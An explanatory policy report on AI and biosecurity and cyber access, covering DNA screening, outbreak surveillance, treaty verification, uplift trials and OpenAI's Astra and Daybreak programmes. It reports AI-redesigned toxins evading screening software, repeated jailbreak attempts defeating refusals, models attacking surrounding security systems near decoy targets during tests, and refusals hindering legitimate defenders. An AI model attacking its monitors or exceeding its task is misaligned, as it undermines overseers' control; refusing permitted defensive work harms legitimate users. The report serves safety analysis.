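AI could help screen DNA by predicting what a sequence does. Traditional software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can now redesign a dangerous protein so that most commercial screening software misses it, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American guidance was due to require screening by function from October 2026. Less than two weeks before then, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not explained how companies should do it.

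A new American policy replaced that guidance on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. The government's standards agency, NIST, will test the programs by trying to evade their checks.

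The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover laboratories without federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes scientists who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering a new sequence.

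Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random company would have roughly a 28 per cent chance of getting through. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen would have a much higher chance of success, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

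Even with better software, people still have to judge whether a customer is legitimate. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year and flags 1 per cent, its staff have 1,000 to investigate. AI can look up a customer's publications, but someone may have to call the university to ask whether the project exists.

### Finding an outbreak in sewage or air

Infected people shed genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor. A surveillance team collects a sample, extracts the DNA and RNA, and reads millions or billions of short fragments. Software then sorts the fragments by organism and looks for genetic sequences that are new or becoming more common.

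AI could help sort the fragments, because most come from harmless microbes and many match nothing in existing databases. METAGENE-1, a 2025 model trained on more than 1.5 trillion nucleotides from wastewater, outperformed earlier genetic models at recognising human pathogens in a benchmark. Discovering an unknown outbreak in a city's sewers is a harder task.

Suppose a city's programme reads a billion fragments a week. When 10,000 people are infected with a new virus, 100 of the fragments come from it, and when 1,000 are infected, ten do. An older method needs 100 fragments to raise an alarm, but a better one needs only ten, so it notices the outbreak at one tenth of the number of infections. The time gained is:

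doubling time × log₂(10) = 7 days × 3.3 ≈ 23 days

This assumes that infections double every week. If they double every three days, the better method gains only about ten days.

If officials take four weeks to respond to either alarm, infections will have grown 16-fold by the time they act, to 16,000 with the better method and 160,000 with the older one. But an alarm based on ten fragments is less certain. If confirming it takes two extra weeks, the better method's lead shrinks to nine days and infections reach 64,000 by the time officials act.

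False alarms could easily use up that time. A network that tests 100 sites every week, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, would produce one false alarm a week on average. Requiring a second positive test with the same error rate would cut this to about one every two years, provided the two tests fail independently. They might not if the same laboratory contaminated both samples.

Existing programmes show both the promise and the difficulty of early detection. In the winter of 2021–22, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested volunteers arriving at four airports. It found one new form of the Omicron variant seven days before anyone else in the country reported it, and another 43 days before. The programme succeeded because it sampled the right people and sequenced quickly, so it provides little evidence about AI. The CDC also already knew which virus to look for.

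Air sampling matters more for agents such as anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. The US government's BioWatch programme has collected air in major cities since 2003. Government auditors counted 149 detections between 2003 and 2014, none of which they could link to an attack. Many were probably triggered by harmless soil bacteria related to the target species. Better analysis might distinguish these bacteria from the targets, but staff also had to collect the filters by hand, and results took up to a day and a half.

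Someone also has to act on a warning of an attack. A Washington Post report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, says the Trump administration's biodefence team has shrunk while new safeguards have been delayed.

### Designing a test

Once scientists know a pathogen's genome, doctors need a test that recognises every common strain without reacting to related but harmless organisms. *Designing sensitive viral diagnostics with machine learning* (Metsky and colleagues, 2022) describes ADAPT, a system trained on about 19,000 laboratory measurements to predict which test designs give a strong signal. It designed tests for 1,933 viruses that infect vertebrates, taking less than two hours for most and less than a day for all but three. The researchers tested some of the designs in the laboratory, and these detected more of a virus's variation than standard designs.

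The delay in COVID-19 testing in the United States in 2020 came after the test had been designed. The CDC had a test within weeks, but the kits it sent to state laboratories gave unreliable results, partly because of contamination, and fixing them took most of February. If cases double every week, a three-week delay lets an outbreak grow eightfold. AI can produce a new design overnight, but laboratories still have to check it on patients' samples, make millions of tests and deliver them to clinics.

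### Tracing an engineered organism

Genetic engineers tend to reuse their favourite components and methods, which leaves patterns in the DNA they make. A program can learn these patterns from sequences whose makers are known and then predict who made a new one. In a public contest, competitors trained models on tens of thousands of plasmids (small circles of DNA that biologists use as tools) from more than 1,300 laboratories. The best entry identified the right laboratory about 82 per cent of the time, and its top ten predictions included the right one about 95 per cent of the time.

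This could help investigators decide where to look first, but it is a poor basis for retaliation because nearly one in five first guesses was wrong. The contest also used plasmids that scientists had openly shared, whereas a secret weapons laboratory would share nothing and might copy another laboratory's habits to frame it.

Proving responsibility takes other evidence and is often slow. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect. A scientific panel later concluded that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Seeking the Source* (2026), as summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, finds that methods have improved since then, but that the country is still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next attack. It also warns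 that AI could design organisms that evade existing methods.

Attribution may do more to prevent war by clearing a suspect than by identifying an attacker. If a new disease appears during a crisis between two governments, each may suspect the other of releasing it. Evidence that the disease arose naturally could stop one of them from retaliating, but both would have to believe it. Russia has spent years spreading disinformation about biological laboratories in Ukraine that work with the United States, and is unlikely to accept an American algorithm's findings about them.

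### Vaccines and drugs

The best example of a treatment found by AI during an outbreak is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used their software to search existing medicines and suggested baricitinib for COVID-19. American regulators authorised emergency use that November. In the largest trial, with more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12 per cent of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who did not. The results came out in March 2022, two years after the researchers suggested the drug.

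Designing a vaccine can take much less time than testing and manufacturing it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Manufacturing, trials and review took another 11 months, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by about 1 per cent. AI might save much more time with a pathogen that is harder to target, or by choosing a candidate less likely to fail in trials. Scientists can also design and test vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, when there is time for slow work.

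Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and companies aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. In that time, 1,000 infections would grow to about 20 million if they doubled every week, but to about 12,000 if masks, ventilation and isolation lengthened the doubling time to four weeks. Early detection and faster vaccines therefore depend on ordinary public health measures to slow the outbreak in the meantime. Gronvall likewise wants more money for hospital preparedness and vaccine research, and considers DNA screening only one of many tools.

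Even vaccines can create a security dilemma. An army planning to spread a disease would first protect its own soldiers, so a rival may find a secret vaccination programme alarming. Offering the vaccine to other countries would make the programme less threatening.

### The Commission's recommendations

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior American policymakers. In July 2026, Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) announced that AI had become the sixteenth technology priority in the group's plan for biological defence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends investment in six areas:

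- surveillance and forecasting that combine data on people, animals, plants and the environment
- diagnosis, the discovery of vaccines and drugs, and planning for outbreaks
- tools for tracing an organism to its laboratory and for telling natural sequences from AI-generated ones
- watermarks and other means of tracing the output of biological design tools, AI models that design molecules, proteins or genomes
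- secure facilities for testing AI models before release, including open-weight ones
- screening that adapts to new threats and covers benchtop machines and "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers.

It also recommends that governments tell AI developers more about biological threats, and that developers give government agencies access to their advanced models. The datasets, testing facilities and experts should be in place before a crisis.

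The list covers the whole course of an attack, which makes sense because no single defence is reliable. But it has no budget or order of priority, and the Commission presents no trials showing how much time or how many lives the defensive tools would save. Watermarks are probably the weakest defence on the list against a determined attacker, who could use a design tool that doesn't add them or try to remove them. The case for surveillance is stronger because it can detect natural outbreaks as well as attacks.

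### Can AI verify the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Almost every country has joined it, but it has no inspection regime. Governments negotiated one for years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. The White House published no plan, and Trump did not specify what the system would observe, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

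Russia nevertheless called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state and the use of advanced technology to strengthen the treaty. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among experts about AI's usefulness, but none thought it could fill the gap alone. He urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content.

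A verification system could draw on scientific papers, patents, equipment sales, DNA orders, satellite images and reports of unusual disease. AI could search this material in many languages for contradictions, such as a small agricultural institute that buys large fermenters and stops publishing. It could also check the reports on laboratories and outbreaks that treaty members submit each year to build confidence. CBW Events (2025), which covers the treaty's meetings, counted a record 117 submissions by mid-December 2025, from just over 60 per cent of members. These reports describe only what governments choose to disclose.

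Biological weapons programmes are hard to detect because lawful laboratories produce the same signals. Vaccine researchers grow dangerous pathogens, infect animals and buy protective equipment, as weapons researchers would, and the Biological Weapons Convention distinguishes the two by their purpose. A weapons programme might also fit into a few rooms of an ordinary research institute, which would make it harder to spot by satellite than missile silos.

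Suppose 10,000 laboratories have the relevant skills and equipment, and five of them secretly work on weapons. A system that flags 80 per cent of the weapons laboratories and 2 per cent of the others would produce four correct alerts and about 200 false ones. Inspectors would have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which alerts were correct, but the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to do so. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

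A government could also learn what the system looks for. DiEuliis, in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that states could use AI to hide activity, distort data and undermine trust. They might publish a stream of plausible papers to disguise a laboratory's real work. AI is therefore more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for answering them, and it is better at catching careless programmes than well-hidden ones.

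### From the speech to Geneva

The treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025. The United States submitted no paper explaining Trump's proposal, but it held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed AI's role in verification as a topic, starting with the question "What exactly is AI?" According to The Trench, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question. Although Russia praised the idea, it had blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

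In 2026, negotiators were still debating whether and how to discuss verification. In February, delegates broadly agreed that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up a working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted the group to consider only the bans on making and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy them, but many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty.

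In August, the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that session, delegates had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including most of the text on what the verification group might discuss. The accounts of both sessions mention no American proposal for an AI verification system.

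The negotiations work by consensus, so any member can still block the report. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of it in recent sessions. The last session before the negotiators' mandate expires runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that started the process in 2022, warned in August that the process could collapse if the negotiators fail. Even if they succeed, the 2027 conference will have to set up the verification group, which would then begin to discuss what verification might involve.

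## Why protective and harmful biology are hard to separate

The Biological Weapons Convention judges research by its purpose, so even inspectors with access to every laboratory would have to work out why scientists were doing their work.

### A treaty about purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs and toxins by purpose instead of listing forbidden ones. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises it, members may not make, keep or obtain germs or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective, and other peaceful purposes". The treaty also bans weapons for delivering them. Because the restriction depends on purpose, scientists can keep dangerous pathogens for vaccine research, and the treaty covers organisms that nobody had created when diplomats wrote it.

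Quantity gives some indication of purpose. A vaccine laboratory might need grams of a bacterium but would struggle to justify having tonnes of it. A small amount reveals little, however, because it can be grown into a large one.

In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested the limits of this rule. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to find out how well it worked. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment and used it to make a harmless stand-in for anthrax, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported engineering, to check whether the American vaccine would stop it.

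The government said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that Article I makes no exception for copying a weapon, and that US officials would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same. The United States had left the projects out of its annual reports to other treaty members and had rejected the draft inspection regime six weeks before the story appeared.

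A rival that learned of such a project would have more reason to worry about the secrecy than about the research. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the country has an offensive programme. If 90 per cent of offensive programmes and 60 per cent of defensive ones would study engineered anthrax, discovering the study raises the rival's estimate only to 14 per cent. If 95 per cent of offensive programmes but only 30 per cent of defensive ones would hide such a study, discovering that the country hid it raises the estimate from there to about 35 per cent. Yet a defensive programme has a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness in a vaccine would help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

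The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the United States was doing the same until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway, but fear of a hidden American programme made the work easier to justify to the scientists.

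AI could make the purpose of biological research even harder to judge. Spies might notice a test range for bomblets, but they would learn little from seeing a data centre where scientists predict how a pathogen could escape a vaccine, because the scientists might be using the same computers to design the next vaccine.

### What vaccine designers and attackers both want to know

Vaccine designers need to know which parts of a pathogen the immune system recognises, and how the pathogen might change to avoid recognition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, to predict which variants would thrive and escape immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that these models also sped up the development of vaccines and treatments.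 A company can use a forecast of dangerous changes to update its vaccine before those changes appear in nature, but an attacker could use the same forecast to decide which changes to look for.

Threat assessment has a similar difficulty. To find out whether a vaccine would stop an altered pathogen, officials must either predict the alteration or make it, which is why the Pentagon wanted the Russian anthrax strain. If they never check, they may buy millions of doses that don't work.

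Sometimes a protective tool needs very little change to become harmful. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system for discovering drugs that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed this aim as an experiment, the system listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than identifying a molecule.

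The same prediction can help defenders and attackers to different degrees. A vaccine designer can use a rough forecast to choose several candidates to test. An attacker would need an organism that combines several traits, such as spreading efficiently, surviving outside the body and causing serious disease, so knowing about one of them may not be enough. But an attacker needs only one of the many possible pathogens that a defender has to prepare for.

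### Helping novices and extending experts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, describes two ways AI could increase biological risk. General models such as Claude and ChatGPT could make biological work easier for people with little training by explaining methods and helping when something goes wrong. Biological design tools could let experts create things they could not have created before.

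Helping novices misuse biology matters most for terrorism, because governments can already hire biologists. Relations between states are affected more by AI that extends what experts can do. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve a state's abilities by a smaller proportion than a novice's, but even a small improvement could be serious when a state already has specialists, laboratories and secret data.

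### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of whether general models help novices. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless one.

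Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Too few people succeeded in either group to conclude that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group, which did not have AI, to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

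They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial to estimate uplift, the increase in a person's ability from using AI. People with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. AI most plausibly gave modest help, mainly in getting people started and further along.

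Even modest help from AI could matter if it compounded across the steps of an attack. If an attack took five steps and a novice had a 30 per cent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five would be about 0.24 per cent. If AI raised each chance to 42 per cent, the total would rise to about 1.3 per cent, more than five times as high. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32, slightly less than for a typical task. One hard step can stop nearly everyone, however much AI helps with the others. But the range of estimates is too wide to rule out compounding.

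Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading instructions. Over the weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial left out some of an attacker's hardest problems. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and tried the steps separately, so they did not have to obtain the materials or make the whole process work. However, they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models they used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

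### Why the exam results look worse

AI does much better on tests done entirely on a computer. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialist questions about laboratory problems. Virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1 per cent, while the best model at the test's release in 2025 scored 43.8 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 59 per cent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

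Such tests also show that AI can help novices answer difficult questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of problems to 57 people without biological expertise. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had longer, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well.

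Zhang and colleagues used models from roughly the same period as Hong and colleagues, so the difference between their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. A person can copy a correct answer into a form, but carrying out a correct instruction in the lab also takes steady hands and the ability to work out why cells have died. An expert can also recognise a bad answer that a novice would follow. *LABBench2* (2026), a new version of an established biology test, reports that models' accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent when its computer-based tasks became more like real research.

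Some researchers think the laboratory trial is too reassuring. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis, according to which people exaggerate how much hands-on skill matters and current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known virus. This does not overturn the trial, because accurate guidance was only part of what the novices lacked. But it makes the result weak evidence of what someone with a year of laboratory training could do with a 2026 model. That person might benefit more than a beginner because they would know what to ask.

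### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

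In its model report of 2 October, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic says it is hard to know whether any model has passed CB-1, so it makes the first judgement as a precaution and applies the matching safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

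It is becoming harder to judge whether models have reached the CB-2 threshold. In *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, Anthropic called its judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers who had it without safeguards. The case that Opus 5.5 remains below CB-2 rests mainly on tests with experts, in which it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on papers' abstracts, and made mistakes that a user without expertise would miss.

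*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the related model Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But it notes that this judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of the model's chemical and biological abilities. If each of eight experts had a 20 per cent chance of finding a way to make the model do an expert's job, all eight would miss it about 17 per cent of the time. More experts would help, especially ones Anthropic did not choose.

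### Tools that extend what experts can do

The clearest evidence about biological design tools comes from *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and produced more than 70,000 altered versions on a computer. Four programs that screen DNA orders failed to recognise many of these versions.

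The researchers told the programs' developers before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The remaining 3 per cent still matters because someone who can produce thousands of versions can try more than one. Wittmann and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. They also had to find out how to defeat the screening before they could repair it.

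Designing an entire pathogen is much harder than redesigning a protein. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could design fairly simple things such as toxins, but not a virus from scratch. Scientists lacked the data to train a model for that, and someone would still have to build and test any virus it designed.

Work published later in 2025 qualified part of that conclusion. Researchers used the Evo models, which learn from DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked in the laboratory. Such viruses cannot infect people and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The designs were based on a small, familiar virus, and Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that workable designs stay close to known ones. They found no published study in which AI had designed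 a new human pathogen that worked.

General models can now do some of this specialist work too. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on predicting how RNA sequences behave and designing better ones. On average, it did better than three-quarters of 57 skilled people who had tried the same task. An early version of Opus 5 was much less reliable on a longer project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Another model, Mythos 5, finished the project in a day. In two attempts, the early Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and then none, because it kept checking its own work.

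Specialist tools are difficult to use, but a general model can choose one, prepare the data and interpret the result. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND test from June 2026 in which AI agents could already do some of this. These abilities weaken the distinction between helping novices and extending what experts can do. If the agents improve, a person with modest training might be able to use an expert's tools, although that person would still need a laboratory to make anything.

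### Why a vaccine is not a patch

The software security practice of finding flaws before attackers do is hard to apply to biology, because nobody can write a patch for the human immune system. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that even a new drug that AI designs in an afternoon still has to pass tests in animals and people.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of independently discovering a weakness. If defenders fix it in three months, the chance that the attacker finds it first is about 1.5 per cent. If a vaccine takes five years, the chance is about 26 per cent. Publishing the weakness would make the risk much higher, so looking for new biological dangers is harder to justify than looking for software flaws. It makes most sense when defenders can use the findings quickly, as the developers of the screening software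 did.

Vaccines also take longer to distribute than software patches. A company can copy a patch for almost nothing and install it on millions of computers in days, although many hospitals take over a year to install one. Each vaccine dose has to be manufactured, delivered and given to someone. A year after countries began giving COVID-19 vaccines to the public, more than four in ten people worldwide had not received a dose, and in low-income countries more than nine in ten had not. Some people will refuse a vaccine, and the pathogen may later change enough to escape it.

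The need for physical production hinders attackers too. A hacker can copy an exploit for free, practise on a private copy of the target, and try again after a failure. A biological attacker needs equipment, materials and skill, may fall ill, and may not know why an experiment failed. A government also has to consider that a contagious disease could spread back across its own border.

The Belfer Center argues that these physical barriers still matter but are weakening. Companies sell synthetic DNA, and some laboratories run experiments for customers elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which a model wrote instructions that let a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. A robot can do the manual work, but someone still has to obtain the materials and work out what to do when the experiment fails. Physical barriers stop protecting people once an attacker releases a contagious pathogen,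 because the pathogen then makes its own copies.

### Defences that are hard to misuse

Some defences avoid most of these problems because building them doesn't require studying how to make a pathogen worse. Air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones scientists have never seen. People can install or store them before an attack, which partly makes up for the slowness of vaccines.

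A simple model that engineers use for airborne infection shows how clean air helps. The chance of infection in a room is:

1 − e<sup>−d/v</sup>

Here d depends on how much infectious material people breathe out and how long others stay in the room, and v is the supply of clean air. If each person in a room has a 30 per cent chance of infection, using filters to triple the supply of clean air cuts that chance to about 11 per cent. The model assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it understates the danger to someone sitting next to an infected person.

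Suppose half of all infections happen in buildings that could have such filters, and the filters prevent 60 per cent of the infections there. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, they now infect 1.4 on average. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection produces about 29 new cases instead of 1,024. The outbreak still grows, but health services have much more time to respond.

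Ultraviolet light reduced the spread of tuberculosis in at least one realistic test. Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs (*Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, 2009). About 35 per cent of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. An ordinary building might get less benefit if its owners installed the lamps badly or failed to maintain them.

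Defences such as masks and air filters do little against contaminated food or diseases that insects carry, and fitting filters in millions of buildings would be expensive. Masks, like vaccines, could also protect an army that planned to spread a disease, but filters in schools, clinics and railway stations would give neighbouring countries much less to fear.

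## Deciding who may use a dual-use capability

Developers and regulators have to decide who gets access to dual-use capabilities, what to withhold from everyone else, and for how long. A government can let anyone buy an air filter, but it may not want everyone to have a model that breaks into computers, or data on how to make a virus spread faster.

### Added harm and added protection

The decision about who may use a capability should depend on what it adds to what people can already get. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools and 110 with a new model, so the model adds only ten. If the developer released it to everyone, defenders could use it to prevent 30 attacks a year, so public release would reduce the total by 20.

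The alternative is to restrict access by offering a model, or its most sensitive functions, only to vetted users. Suppose defenders would then prevent only 12 attacks a year, because many of them could not get the model, and one in ten of the added attacks would still happen. Restriction would prevent 11 attacks on balance, which is fewer than public release would. But if public release would add 40 attacks, it would cause ten more than it prevented, while restriction would still prevent eight on balance. In this example, restriction is better if public release would add more than 20 attacks a year.

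Real estimates are much rougher, because developers can compare a new model with free ones on the same tasks but can only guess how many attackers would use it. This uncertainty is a reason to start with a narrow release, since a company can widen access later but cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The case for caution is stronger in biology, where one successful attack could outweigh years of benefits.

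Many people who need protection don't need the capability itself. A clinic only needs patched software, though the people who maintain that software may need the model. A developer that knows who needs what can then choose what to restrict:

| What to restrict | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's trained parameters) | The developer can monitor use and withdraw access | Users depend on one company, and thieves may steal the weights |
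| Functions | The public keeps the harmless uses | Refusals hinder defenders, and attackers look for ways round them |
| Users | Defenders can get functions that are too dangerous for the public | Vetting favours established organisations and can miss a stolen account |
| Training data | The model does not learn some dangerous skills | Anyone who has the data can train the model further |
| Publication | Defenders get time to prepare | Other researchers cannot check or use the findings |

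### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI limited both what GPT-6 Astra could do and who could use it when it released the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer once its browser opened a malicious file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

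The public version is meant to refuse such work. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 59 per cent. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, programs that screen for misuse, and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

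These safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Vetted defenders can get more help through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. In August 2026, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find flaws, build exploits and test networks.

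OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of them, the Blue version with 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, with 95 per cent. So for the most dangerous work, the important boundary is between Blue and Red. Blue may make everyday defence much easier, but a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious will probably need Red.

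OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised. Since September, people with individual accounts have also had to use a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. These checks help against impostors and stolen accounts, but they are weaker against a real security company that does unauthorised work after attesting that it won't.

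The risk also grows with the number of users. Cyber Daily reports that 2,000 organisations have signed up to Daybreak. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misusing its access or losing control of it in a year, the chance of at least one case would be about 86 per cent. With 200 organisations, it would be 18 per cent. This supports giving most users Blue and fewer users Red, since a lapse in Blue would do less damage.

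Vetting users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but an honest customer could still cause harm if a model behaved differently outside the test. OpenAI therefore monitors what Astra does as well as what users ask for.

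In its September announcement, OpenAI offered Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It gave no date or measurable condition for that step. It could, for example, have promised to widen access once outside testers had failed to defeat the safeguards in a set number of hours and the makers of major operating systems had fixed the most serious flaws. Defenders could then have planned for the change, and outsiders could have told whether the company was keeping a restriction longer than necessary.

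### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

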